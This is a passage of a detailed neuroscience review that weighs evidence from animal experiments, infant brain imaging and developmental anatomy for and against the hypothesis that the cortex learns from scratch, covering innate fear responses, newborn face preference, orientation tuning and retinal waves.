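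These children often keep some cortex, but Merker argued that it doesn't account for their abilities. Many of the children hear better than they see, although more of their visual cortex than their auditory cortex tends to survive.

All this shows that the rest of the brain can do a great deal, as Byrnes's hypothesis requires, but it is weaker evidence that the cortex starts out useless. An intact cortex might contain innate circuits that duplicate those of the brainstem, and an animal that lost them would hardly be worse off. In most of these animals the striatum and cerebellum also survived. The hamsters that never played are not a counterexample to the hypothesis, because play and motherhood begin long after birth, when the missing areas, if intact, would have had time to learn. The children raise a smaller difficulty for Byrnes, because they had learned to recognize people and tunes with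 little or no cortex, so some other part of the brain can learn more than a simple tally.

### Escaping from a looming shape

The mouse's escape from a bird is a clear example of a useful, unlearned reaction traced to a specific circuit. Yilmaz and Meister (2013) showed laboratory mice a dark disc that grew rapidly on a screen overhead, like a diving hawk. Most of the mice ran for shelter or froze the first time they saw it. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018) followed the signal from the superior colliculus to the periaqueductal grey, both in the midbrain. The connections between them are weak, so the periaqueductal grey fires only when the evidence of a threat is strong and lasts long enough. When the researchers silenced this route, the mice froze instead of running.

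The visual cortex seems to adjust the strength of the colliculus's response to looming shapes without supplying the detector. When Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014) silenced the visual cortex, neurons in the colliculus responded less strongly to looming shapes but were just as selective for them. Freezing fits Byrnes's division less neatly. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2015) traced it along a route from the colliculus through the thalamus to the lateral amygdala, which Byrnes places in the Learning Subsystem. The colliculus has already detected the threat before the signal reaches the amygdala, but if the amygdala relays that signal correctly the first time, that part of the amygdala is useful before it has learned.

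### A cortical area that responds to foxes

Part of the cortex seems to do more than relay an alarm signal when mice react to fox odour. Each sensory neuron in the nose has one type of odour receptor, and neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same two spots in the olfactory bulb. Up to that point, the wiring is much the same in every mouse. The bulb then sends signals to at least five regions, including the piriform cortex and the neighbouring cortical amygdala.

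Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, tested which of these regions are necessary for the reaction. They put mice in a chamber with four quadrants and blew an odour into one of them. A score of 0 meant a mouse spent a quarter of its time in that quadrant, as expected by chance, and −100 meant it stayed out altogether. A chemical from fox secretions scored about −80, a component of rose oil scored about +50, and most odours scored close to 0.

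The researchers then gave neurons in the bulb a protein that silences them under light. By aiming the light at one target region, they could cut off the bulb's input to that region alone. In one group, they silenced the neurons of the cortical amygdala itself.

| What the light silenced | Score for fox odour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −65 to −82 in different groups |
| The olfactory bulb | −18 |
| The bulb's input to the cortical amygdala | −8 |
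| Neurons of the cortical amygdala | −15 |
| The bulb's input to the piriform cortex | −67 |
| The bulb's input to the olfactory tubercle | −61 |

When the light went off, the mice avoided the odour again. Cutting off the input to the cortical amygdala also eliminated the attraction to the rose odour. The negative results are less certain, because the light may not have reached enough of the piriform cortex or the tubercle.

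In another experiment, Root and colleagues marked the neurons of the cortical amygdala that responded to an odour, then activated them with light three weeks later, without any odour. Mice avoided the quadrant where the light activated neurons marked with fox odour (−49) and sought out the one where it activated neurons marked with rose odour (+42). Activating neurons marked with a neutral odour had no effect. By contrast, when earlier researchers activated arbitrary groups of neurons in the piriform cortex, mice reacted only after learning to associate the activation with something good or bad.

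The mice were adults, so the cortical amygdala had had weeks to learn, though not from encounters with foxes. A defender of learning from scratch could suppose that the fox chemical irritates the nose and that the cortical amygdala learns from this pain within minutes. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that irritation is possible, since the chemical activates pain-sensing nerves. But they cite experiments in which rodents stopped freezing after losing the olfactory bulb and kept freezing after damage to the nerve that carries irritation.

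The review *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* reports that mice without the upper part of the bulb don't fear the fox chemical, but learn to if it comes with an injection that makes them ill. They can therefore still smell it, but have lost the unlearned connection between this smell and fear.

### Byrnes's search for another route

Byrnes's model requires the signal to take a different route. In his model, every sense sends one copy of its signals to the Learning Subsystem and another to the Steering Subsystem. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, and taste signals go to both the gustatory cortex and a nucleus in the medulla. In *I’m confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, he suggests that passing through the cortex would scramble a signal too much for an innate circuit to use.

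The direct connection to the hypothalamus to which he gave even odds was reported in a study of rats. It involved neurons that make the hunger hormone ghrelin, and he suspected it served feeding rather than fear of predators. Fish have a direct path from the nose to the hypothalamus, but he found no report of one in mammals. In December 2023 he found a more promising candidate, an unusual group of glomeruli in the rodent olfactory bulb that receive signals from neurons tuned to predator odours and pheromones. They connect to an area near the septum that he already counted as part of the Steering Subsystem.

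Such a route may well exist, but it wouldn't remove the problem. Root and colleagues blocked only the route to the cortical amygdala, and the mice almost stopped avoiding the odour. If a bypass carries information about foxes, it isn't enough to make a mouse avoid the odour. Byrnes could suggest that the bypass only trains the cortical amygdala, which then controls the behaviour. But a mouse that had never smelled the odour would then need time to learn before it reacted, and a teaching signal strong enough to train the cortical amygdala quickly ought to have some effect of its own.

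### Where the boundary could go

Another solution is to move the cortical amygdala into the Steering Subsystem, as Byrnes thought he might do with the medial amygdala. Howe and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this, but only for half of the area. They found that activating neurons at the front of the posterolateral cortical amygdala makes mice avoid a place, while activating those at the back attracts them to it. The front connects mainly to the medial amygdala and the back mainly to the nucleus accumbens. Silencing the neurons that project to the medial amygdala weakened the avoidance of fox odour and left the attraction to rose odour intact. Silencing those that project to the nucleus accumbens did the reverse.

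The two ends also consist of different cells. Neurons at the front resemble those of the medial amygdala in the genes they use, and neurons at the back resemble those of the piriform cortex. Byrnes could therefore move the front, together with the medial amygdala, out of the parts that learn from scratch, and he would have a reason besides saving his hypothesis. His hypothesis would then be compatible with an innate aversion to fox odour. But the pathway for attraction to rose odour runs from the back, which looks like ordinary old cortex, to the nucleus accumbens, and he counts both as parts that learn from scratch. He could object that a laboratory mouse is more likely to have met something like a rose odour, perhaps in its food, than anything like a fox odour. Howe and colleagues tested behaviour with only one attractive and one aversive odour, so this remains possible.

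Moving the front of the cortical amygdala into the Steering Subsystem would also be awkward because it would make an exception to the rule that the whole pallium learns from scratch. Embryonic origin otherwise limits how freely Byrnes can redraw his boundary. Aburto-Ponce, Fernández-Aburto and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-dependent critical period for synaptic plasticity in the rat olfactory amygdala*, note that the cortical amygdala and the piriform cortex both develop from the pallium, whereas the medial amygdala has an origin closer to that of the striatum.

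The area's activity doesn't look like that of a simple innate relay either. Howe and colleagues recorded from 345 neurons in 13 mice while the animals smelled two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours. The pattern across many neurons indicated which odour was present, as it does in the piriform cortex, but neither single neurons nor the whole pattern distinguished good odours from bad. When the researchers marked neurons at the back that responded to fox odour and later activated only those, the mice were attracted. One explanation is that each odour activates both outputs and the balance between them determines what the mouse does. However, the researchers held the animals' heads still during the recordings, and an odour may affect the area differently when a mouse can run away from it.

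A neighbouring part of the cortical amygdala also seems to learn. Aburto-Ponce and colleagues studied slices of its anterior nucleus from young rats and tried to strengthen the synapses that carry signals from the olfactory bulb. This worked best in slices from rats 16 to 25 days old and failed in slices from rats about a month old. If one nostril had been blocked soon after birth, the synapses could still change at a month. *Encoding of odor information and reward anticipation in anterior cortical amygdaloid nucleus* (2026) links neurons in this nucleus to odours that signal a reward. If the regions that handle fox odour can learn too, they are like a pretrained network, which Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch excludes.

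Byrnes proposes that the cortex in general combines large-scale order with local randomness. The piriform cortex, which adjoins the cortical amygdala, fits this description much better. In *Spatial segregation of piriform output neurons toward cognitive and emotional networks*, Chen and Wilson (2026) found that neurons projecting to the basolateral amygdala and to the orbitofrontal cortex occupy different parts of the piriform cortex, with little overlap, even though odour signals seem to arrive at random. The cortical amygdala has about 170,000 cells in a mouse, so it is a small exception by volume. But it shows that evolution can build an unlearned response into tissue of cortical origin. Researchers therefore can't infer from embryology whether the much larger neocortex has such responses, and have to check it area by area.

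## Evidence from human newborns

Researchers mostly infer what babies know from where they look, because they can't silence part of a human baby's neocortex to find out what it does. In a typical experiment, a baby watches one display until it loses interest. The researchers then change something, and if the baby looks for longer, they conclude that it noticed. Some psychologists have inferred from such experiments that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, numbers and even morality. If newborns had that knowledge in the neocortex, the neocortex would not learn from scratch. But in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (2023), Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that cortical control of movement is "absent at birth", so a newborn's gaze can't reveal knowledge in its cortex.

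### When the cortex starts to move the body

In adults, the primary motor cortex sends commands to the spinal cord and the nerves of the face, but in infant rats it only receives sensory input. While a young rat sleeps, its brainstem makes its limbs and whiskers twitch hundreds of thousands of times a day, and neurons in the motor cortex fire only after the twitches. This is still true at 20 days, close to weaning. Fibres from the motor cortex reach the spinal motor neurons within days of birth, yet electrically stimulating the motor cortex at 25 days produces only simple movements, such as extending the wrist. By contrast, stimulating the red nucleus, a movement centre in the midbrain, moves the forelimb of a one-week-old rat.

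Kittens are almost as mature at birth as human babies. Before they are 60 days old, stimulating the motor cortex produces movement at only 5% of sites, compared with about 67% at 81 to 90 days.

The human evidence is less direct. A stroke in an adult's cortex often causes immediate paralysis, but a similar stroke around birth causes no detectable problem with movement at first. Its disabling effects typically appear after six months or more. The fibre tracts that link the parietal cortex to the frontal areas that direct gaze are not evident until about three months. An electrical signal that precedes planned eye movements in adults is still absent at six months. Blumberg and Adolph conclude that the cortex begins to control movement between three and six months.

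The motor cortex is already active before then. Glanz, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2023), in *Neural decoding reveals specialized kinematic tuning after an abrupt cortical transition*, trained computer programs that could reconstruct the forelimb movements of 8- and 12-day-old rats from the firing of neurons in their motor cortex. At these ages, then, the motor cortex represents the limb's movement but doesn't control it. Claims about babies often fail to distinguish between activity, representation and control. A brain scan can establish activity and sometimes representation, but it is too slow to show whether the activity came before or after a movement.

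Glanz and colleagues also took a program trained on one pup's neurons and tested it on another's. It worked much better when the pups were 8 days old than when they were 12 days old, so the code seems to start out similar across pups and become more individual. Learning would cause this change, but maturation might too.

### What a baby's gaze can prove

Researchers have overestimated the newborn cortex before. In the 1980s, some showed newborns bars tilted at 45° until the babies lost interest. When the researchers then showed them bars tilted at 135°, the babies looked again. The researchers took this as proof that newborns were using their visual cortex, because they believed only the cortex had neurons tuned to the angle of a line. But such neurons also exist in the superior colliculus and even in the retina.

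The findings that matter most for theories of values concern helping. Infants aged six and ten months watched one shape help another up a hill and a third get in its way, and then reached more often for the helper. A later study found the same preference in three-month-olds by measuring where they looked, and one psychologist inferred an "innate moral core". If the cortex cannot direct a three-month-old's gaze, either older parts of the brain judge the helper or the infants respond to something simpler in the display. Byrnes could accept either explanation.

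### No influence or weak influence

Two groups of developmental scientists published replies. In one, *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) point out that adult thinking also relies on loops between the cortex and older brain structures, so a behaviour that the brainstem produces may still involve abstract thought. They propose that the cortex influences gaze weakly at first and more strongly as the infant grows.

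Aslin, Fox and colleagues, in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, object that most of the evidence comes from rodents and that none of it shows directly that the human cortex is disconnected from the control of the eyes. They also ask why measures of looking agree so well with brain recordings if the cortex plays no part in looking. For example, estimates of how sharply infants see are similar whether they come from eye movements or from electrical signals in the visual cortex. This agreement is some evidence that the cortex is involved in looking, but the measures could also agree because the eyes send the same information to the cortex and the colliculus.

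*Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph's reply, adds data from macaques and compares species on a common timeline of 271 developmental events. Stimulating the motor cortex starts to produce movement at a similar point on this timeline in rats, cats and macaques, and Blumberg and Adolph think the human equivalent is unlikely to come before six months. They write that magnetic stimulation of a newborn's motor cortex triggers electrical activity in the arm muscles without moving the arm, although their first article had said that it elicits movements. They concede that they found no study in any species that stimulated the cortex to test when it begins to control the eyes.

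The disagreement is therefore narrow. Both sides accept that signals flow into the cortex from the start and that the brainstem helps control movement throughout life. Blumberg and Adolph think the cortex has no influence on behaviour for the first three to six months, while Liu and colleagues think it has a small influence that grows. The evidence that this influence starts late is good for limb movements but much weaker for eye movements, which matter most for claims about infant knowledge.

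If Blumberg and Adolph are right, the cortex meets Byrnes's definition only trivially for the first few months, because its output doesn't reach the muscles and so can't help the baby. Genes could still be building useful circuits there that would start to work once the connections matured, as teeth come through without learning. If Liu and colleagues are right, the cortex has an influence from birth, which might or might not be useful. In either case, researchers have to find out what the infant cortex represents and whether those representations came from experience.

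### A newborn's preference for faces

Babies turn towards faces within an hour of birth, according to *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review. Three dark squares arranged like two eyes and a mouth attract them too. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* adds that newborns prefer open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one.

John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that two mechanisms explain how infants respond to faces. The first, Conspec, is an inborn detector below the cortex that responds to the rough layout of a face. The second, Conlern, is in the cortex and learns to recognize faces from the examples that Conspec brings into view. Their proposal is close to Byrnes's division between a Steering Subsystem and a Learning Subsystem, and to the account of how chicks imprint, which Johnson also studied.

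Researchers disagree about how specific the inborn preference for faces is. As *Face perception and processing in early infancy* explains, some think it evolved to detect faces, and others think a more general preference is enough. Newborns like top-heavy patterns, which have more detail in the upper half, as faces do. By three months they prefer only actual faces. For the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, this dispute matters less than which part of the brain is responsible. *Fast Detector/First Responder* favours a route through the superior colliculus, partly because the newborn cortex is immature. *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, which tested chicks and human newborns with the same images, suggests that many vertebrates may share the preference. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, so a shared mechanism would probably be in an older part of the brain.

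Newborns prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, and they must have learned this preference after birth because they couldn't have seen her before then. Some part of the brain therefore learns about faces very quickly, so it is risky to assume that any ability in a baby a few days old is inborn.

### Do newborns imitate?

In the late 1970s Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. Babies can't see their own tongues, so to copy the movement they would have to match what they see to the muscles that produce it. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* calls this the correspondence problem. If newborns could solve it without practice, some part of their brain would contain a detailed innate mapping, which some researchers have placed in the cortex.

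Later results were mixed. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* summarizes Moshe Anisfeld's review of 26 experiments that tested 15 gestures. Babies copied tongue protrusion in 12 of 23 tests and mouth opening in 3 of 16. All 11 tongue tests that failed used demonstrations shorter than 40 seconds, and all those with demonstrations longer than a minute succeeded.

A possible explanation is that babies stick out their tongues when something interests or excites them, and a longer performance gives them more time to become excited. Blumberg and Adolph note that babies stick out their tongues spontaneously most often at birth and less often over the next three months. However, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues did a frame-by-frame analysis of videos of 42 babies up to three days old in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019). They found that the babies also copied a head tilt and finger gestures,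 which excitement does not easily explain. But an earlier study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), which tested 106 infants four times between one and nine weeks of age, found that they were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different gesture as after seeing the same one.

Newborn imitation, even if it is real, is a poor argument against cortical learning from scratch. Blumberg and Adolph argue that a newborn's visual cortex lacks the long-range connections it would need to drive the motor cortex, and they suggest looking to the superior colliculus for an explanation instead.

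### Faces, places and bodies in the infant cortex

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of the brain are active by measuring changes in blood oxygen. Adults have patches of cortex that respond more to faces, places or bodies than to anything else. Looking for these patches in awake infants is difficult because the baby has to lie still and watch videos in a noisy scanner. In *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, Deen and colleagues (2017) scanned a few infants and found no region that responded more to faces or scenes than to objects.

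*Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports usable data from 52 infants aged 2 to 9 months, collected with a better scanner coil that the researchers built. The main results come from 26 of the infants, and about 20 had enough data for the strictest test. In each infant, the researchers used part of the data to find the spots that responded most strongly to faces compared with objects, then used the rest to check whether those spots responded more to faces than to objects, bodies and scenes. The spots did respond more to faces, and the tests for scenes and bodies also succeeded. The selective responses were in roughly the same places as in adults. Four other regions that are selective in adults showed no significant selectivity in the infants.

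Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) analysed a larger dataset, which included many of the same infants, in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*. They found face-selective responses even in the younger half, aged about two to five months. One of these responses was in the medial prefrontal cortex, where an adult's response to a face depends partly on how good or attractive the person seems. These findings don't show that the infants make such judgements.

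Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, combined new scans with some of the 2022 data, for a total of 32 infants. All three regions that respond preferentially to scenes in adults also did in the infants, including a group of 22 who could not yet crawl, so this preference can develop before infants find their own way around. The preference didn't measurably change with age, although scans of single infants are noisy enough to hide a gradual change.

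Scalp recordings suggest a later start. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, used electroencephalography (EEG) to test 45 infants, some at more than one age. They found no reliable face-specific response at three to four months. One first appeared at four to six months, and responses specific to limbs and corridors followed at six to eight months. These infants saw grey still pictures for about a quarter of a second each, whereas infants in the scanner watched colourful videos, which might produce stronger responses.

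*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* argues that early responses to films of faces may reflect movement and simple visual features. The 2022 study partly addresses this objection for curves and coarse detail. Those features were most common in the object videos and in the swirling patterns between videos, but the face region responded more to faces. The place region, however, responded to the swirling patterns about as strongly as to scenes, and nobody has explained why.

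### Categories at two months

*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. The researchers scanned 130 awake infants at about two months and could analyse 101 of them, along with 44 at nine months and 17 adults. The infants saw pictures of 12 kinds of things, including cats, trees and shopping carts. For each pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were. They tested whether two animals produced more similar patterns than an animal and an object, after allowing for size, colour and two measures of shape. The table gives the correlations between the brain patterns and each distinction.

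| Distinction | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large or small object | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

At two months the effects are small but clearly above zero. Infants do not distinguish animate from inanimate things in their looking until about ten months, so the cortex seems to represent this distinction long before it affects their behavior.

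The researchers also compared the infants' brain patterns with those of an artificial network for recognizing pictures, and found that a trained network matched them better than an untrained one. The visual cortex of a two-month-old therefore no longer resembles a randomly initialized network, but this doesn't contradict learning from scratch, because two months is a long time to learn. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has been awake for nearly 500 hours by two months of age. Faces are in view for about a quarter of waking time in the first three months, so the baby has seen faces for about 120 of those hours. From a survey of 222 parents and caregivers, Kamps and colleagues estimate that a two-month-old has also spent about 146 waking hours moving through its surroundings, mostly in someone's arms or a pram.

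Young infants may have enough visual experience to learn visual categories from it. Kamps and colleagues cite artificial networks that learned from only 200 hours of video from one child's head camera and reached 70% of the accuracy of a leading network. But the child was older, and very young infants see much less sharply. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the categories quickly or are born able to distinguish them. Experimenters can't settle the question by keeping all faces out of a baby's sight, as they have done with monkeys.

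The most relevant human evidence comes from much younger babies. In a study that Aslin and colleagues cite, Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded EEG from babies one to four days old. Face-like patterns produced a stronger response upright than upside down, apparently in cortical areas that overlap with the adult face network. Babies that young have seen few faces, so the difference may well be unlearned. However, Blumberg and Adolph suggest that older brain structures, rather than the cortex, could be detecting the face and passing the signal on, as Conspec would.

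The pathways that could carry such signals within the cortex form early. *Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth* (Chawarska, Vernetti and colleagues, 2025) found that in 310 newborns, on average nine days old, activity already rises and falls together in areas that later process faces and social signals. *Development of the social perception pathway across the third trimester of gestation* (2026) traces these pathways back to before birth. Byrnes accepts that large-scale connections like these are innate, and a scanner can't show how individual cells within each area connect.

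## Anatomical and physiological evidence on how the cortex is first wired

Each point in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so scans can't show how single cells connect. To find out how they connect before an animal has learned anything, researchers study mice, ferrets and cats, whose eyes open days or weeks after birth. They can record from individual neurons on the day the eyes open, silence neurons before then, or raise an animal in complete darkness. Most of this research is on the visual cortex, because what an animal sees is fairly easy to control.

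### How genes lay out the cortex

The cortex begins as a sheet of dividing cells. Small groups of cells at its edges release signalling proteins, which become more dilute with distance, so the concentration around a cell depends on its position. One of these proteins, FGF8, comes from the front. Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001) increased the amount of FGF8 at the front of the cortex in mouse embryos, and the boundaries between areas moved backwards. When they added a second source at the back, some mice grew a partial second copy of the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers.

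New neurons migrate outwards and settle in layers, which anatomists number from 1 at the surface to 6 at the bottom. The deepest layers form first. *A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories* (2026) reports that layer 6 neurons are in place at 15 weeks of gestation and layer 4 neurons at 20 to 22 weeks, while layer 2 and 3 neurons are clearly visible only at 34 weeks. Layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus. Layers 2 and 3, which researchers usually treat as one layer, mostly exchange signals with other parts of the cortex.

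Molecules along the way help growing nerve fibres find their targets. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* (Leighton and Lohmann, 2016) explains that proteins called ephrins form gradients across the visual cortex, which guide fibres from the thalamus so that signals from neighbouring parts of the visual field arrive roughly next to each other. This guidance works even without neural activity. Cell types also tend to connect with particular partners. Chandelier cells, for example, which are inhibitory neurons, form nearly all their synapses on the short stretch of another neuron where its outgoing pulses begin.

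Byrnes classes all of this as architecture. The rules determine which cell types connect and roughly where, but rarely which individual cells do.

### Protomap and protocortex

In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed that the dividing cells that produce cortical neurons already carry a map of the future cortical areas, which he called a protomap, and pass it on to those neurons. In 1989 Dennis O'Leary argued instead for a protocortex, in which new neurons are much the same everywhere until fibres from the thalamus cause them to form different areas.

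Experiments have supported both views. Miyashita-Lin and colleagues (1999) studied mutant mice whose thalamic fibres never reach the cortex, and found that the usual genes were still active in the usual regions at birth. But when Schlaggar and O'Leary (1991) moved pieces of embryonic visual cortex into the touch area of newborn rats, the transplants developed the clusters of cells that normally represent whiskers. Later work by O'Leary's group partly supported each view. In mice without fibres from the visual thalamus, a general visual region formed, but the primary visual area did not become genetically distinct from its neighbours (Chou and colleagues, 2013).

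Researchers long had too little fetal tissue to study the question in humans. In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025), Xuyu Qian and colleagues mapped gene activity in more than 18 million cells from eight areas of the fetal cortex. Across most of the cortex, the cells changed gradually from front to back, as one would expect from gradients. But they changed abruptly between the primary visual area and its neighbour, and this border was already present at 20 weeks. That is far too early for vision to have caused it, but it doesn't completely rule out an influence from the thalamus, whose fibres are already just beneath the cortex at that age.

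However, a 2025 atlas of the mouse visual cortex, by Gao, van Velthoven and colleagues, shows that some of the finer cell types appear only around eye opening or a week later. Cheng, Butrus and colleagues (2022) had already found that some types in layers 2 and 3 do not form properly in mice raised in the dark, so even a cell's type can depend partly on experience.

Most researchers now accept a mixture of protomap and protocortex. That makes little difference to the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, which allows genes to lay out the areas in any detail. A protomap would be a problem for the hypothesis only if it also supplied connections that made an area useful.

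### Edges before sight

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire strongly when an edge at a certain angle crosses their part of the visual field, and weakly at other angles. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered this orientation tuning in cats, and in 1963 they reported it in kittens that had not had normal visual experience. Orientation tuning is probably the best candidate for innate content in the neocortex.

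In the discussion under *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the commenter who asked why evolution would not supply edge detectors pointed out that animals with their eyelids sewn shut still have orientation tuning. Closed lids let some blurred light through, so raising animals in the dark is a better test. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, a review of the evidence, cites ferrets that developed orientation tuning despite living in darkness from before the age when light through the lids could affect their brains. According to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, kittens deprived of vision in both eyes for their first three weeks also develop normal maps of preferred angles, but the maps deteriorate if the deprivation continues.

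*Rapid development of motion-streak coding in the mouse visual cortex* (2022) reports that in mice, orientation tuning is present at eye opening in higher visual areas as well as the primary visual area. It adds that the origin of this tuning is still largely unknown.

In *Neuronal activity is not required for the initial formation and maturation* (2015), Hagihara and colleagues tested whether the tuning depends on neural activity. They gave some of the future layer 2/3 neurons in mouse embryos a gene for a potassium channel that makes neurons hard to excite. The treated cells made up only about 5% to 30% of the layer, depending on the region, but Leighton and Lohmann report that this was enough to reduce synchronized firing in both layer 2/3 and layer 4. In adulthood, the treated neurons were as selective for angle as those of untreated mice, even if the mice had grown up in the dark. Activity,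 but not vision, was needed to correct an imbalance present at eye opening, when too many neurons prefer the same angle.

This is good evidence that a neuron in layer 2/3 doesn't need normal activity of its own to become tuned. It doesn't show that tuning would develop in a completely silent visual system, because the retina, the thalamus and most of the cortex were still firing.

Ferrets seem to depend more on activity. Leighton and Lohmann describe an experiment in which researchers blocked all activity in the ferret visual cortex between the fourth and seventh weeks after birth, and tuning stayed at the level of a four-week-old. Sewing the eyelids shut did less damage, so spontaneous activity probably helps. At eye opening, ferret neurons are not yet selective for the direction of movement, and they need visual experience to become so. Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues report in *The nature-nurture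 transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations* that experience also makes the ferret cortex's responses reliable, by reorganizing a network that already has some structure.

### Connections between similar neurons

In *The emergence of functional microcircuits in visual cortex* (2013), Ho Ko and colleagues filmed the responses of layer 2/3 neurons in living mice, then cut slices from the same tissue and tested which of those neurons were connected. At eye opening, many neurons already responded best to edges at a particular angle, but pairs with similar preferences were no more likely to be connected than other pairs. About ten days later, pairs with similar preferences were more likely to be connected. If genes had wired a complete edge-detecting circuit, we might expect this pattern from the start.

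To test whether mice learn these connections by seeing, the same laboratory repeated the experiment with mice that had lived in darkness since shortly before eye opening (Ko, Mrsic-Flogel and Hofer, *Emergence of Feature-Specific Connectivity in Cortical Microcircuits*, 2014). Neurons that preferred similar angles were again more than twice as likely to connect as neurons that preferred perpendicular ones. The sample was small, with 44 of 233 possible connections found in six mice, but it gives no sign that the pattern depends on vision.

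Some other changes did depend on vision. Neurons that did not respond to visual stimuli lost most of their connections to one another in mice with normal visual experience, but not in dark-reared mice. Connections between neurons that responded alike to films of natural scenes also became less selective in dark-reared mice than in mice with normal experience.

| Feature of the visual cortex | At eye opening | What it depends on |
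|---|---|---|
| Rough map of the visual field | Present | Guidance molecules, with refinement by spontaneous activity |
| Orientation tuning in mice | Present | Neither vision nor normal activity in layer 2/3 |
| More connections between similarly tuned neurons in mice | Absent | Not vision, but perhaps spontaneous activity |
| Fewer connections between unresponsive neurons in mice | Absent | Vision |
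| Same preferred angle through both eyes in mice | Absent | Vision |
| Direction tuning in ferrets | Absent | Vision |

The rough map is innate under the earlier distinction between wiring that forms without neural activity and wiring that depends on it. Everything that needs vision is learned. Orientation tuning is probably partly innate, and the connections between similar neurons are probably learned from signals the brain itself produces.

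### Tuning from random wiring

Even if neurons' preferences for certain angles were completely innate, genes would not need to specify any neuron's angle. Some retinal cells respond to light and others to dark. A cortical neuron that happens to receive its strongest input from one light-preferring cell and one dark-preferring cell beside it will respond best to an edge that runs between them. Dario Ringach (2004) showed in a computer model that such haphazard sampling of nearby cells can give cortical neurons orientation tuning. Similarly, some units in an untrained artificial network prefer certain angles because their random weights are rarely perfectly balanced.

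Some of the tuning may also originate in the eye. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) found that retinal cells become selective for angles largely without neural activity.

A neuron's lineage also seems to influence its tuning. According to a profile of Kenichi Ohki by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, his laboratory found similar tuning in neurons descended from the same stem cell. Leighton and Lohmann describe a possible mechanism. Sister neurons often share direct electrical links early in life, so they tend to fire together and may keep the same inputs as a result. This would give related neurons the same preferred angle but wouldn't determine what that angle is.

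These findings weaken the argument that edge detectors refute learning from scratch. Even shard theory's stricter version, which requires random local wiring, could still be true if the tuning is a by-product of random sampling. Byrnes's definition is easier to satisfy, because a neuron's response to edges helps the animal only if later circuits can use it. If the preferred angles vary from one animal to the next, genes can't wire those circuits in advance to match what each neuron represents. If a newly sighted mouse used orientation signals from its cortex to guide its behaviour correctly at first sight, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, but the tuning experiments did not test this.

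### Retinal waves as training data

A mouse's eyelids stay closed for about two weeks after birth. During this time, neighbouring cells in the retina fire one after another, so that waves of activity sweep across it. The waves travel to the superior colliculus and, through the thalamus, to the visual cortex. Leighton and Lohmann report that a wave starts at matching places and moves in matching directions in the colliculus and the cortex. The cortex also produces its own activity, including events that involve more than 80% of the recorded neurons and continue after researchers remove the eye.

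Because neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time, the waves contain information about which parts of the retina are next to each other. A learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together can therefore sharpen the rough map laid out by ephrins. In mice with normal waves in only some parts of the retina, fibres from those parts formed a normal map in the colliculus, while fibres from the other parts spread too widely. In another experiment, researchers used light to make the retinal cells of both eyes fire. The two eyes' fibres failed to separate properly in the brain when the eyes fired together, but separated properly when they fired more than a tenth of a second apart. The inner ear also produces bursts of activity before hearing begins, and changing their timing without changing the overall amount of firing leaves connections in the auditory brainstem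 less precise.

Ge and colleagues (2021) found that the waves contain information about motion as well as neighbours. For a few days before a mouse's eyes open, the waves tend to move across the retina in the same direction as the image of the world will when the mouse walks forward. *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see*, a news release from AAAS, the publisher of *Science*, compares this to dreaming of walking through an unfamiliar world. When the researchers disrupted this directional bias, neurons in the superior colliculus developed abnormal responses to movement.

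A cortex could also learn to detect edges from spontaneous activity. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008) trained a learning procedure on simulated spontaneous activity, and it produced edge detectors similar to those it produces when trained on photographs of nature. In the model in *Spontaneous Retinal Waves Can Generate Long-Range Horizontal Connectivity in Visual Cortex*, connections between neurons start out random, and waves strengthen those between neurons that respond most to edges at the same angle. That could explain why such connections appear in mice that have never seen anything, since the retina stays active in the dark.

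Retinal waves are therefore something like training data that genes supply. A programmer who trained a network on computer-generated pictures before showing it real ones would still say that it learned from scratch. By the same reasoning, the finding is compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis, but it reduces what the hypothesis implies, because a cortex that learns from scratch on data generated by genes can still contain information that evolution selected. How much it can contain depends on what generates the data. A cortex can learn from retinal waves which points are neighbours and how they move together, but it is hard to see how it could learn from them what a snake looks like, let alone what cheating is.

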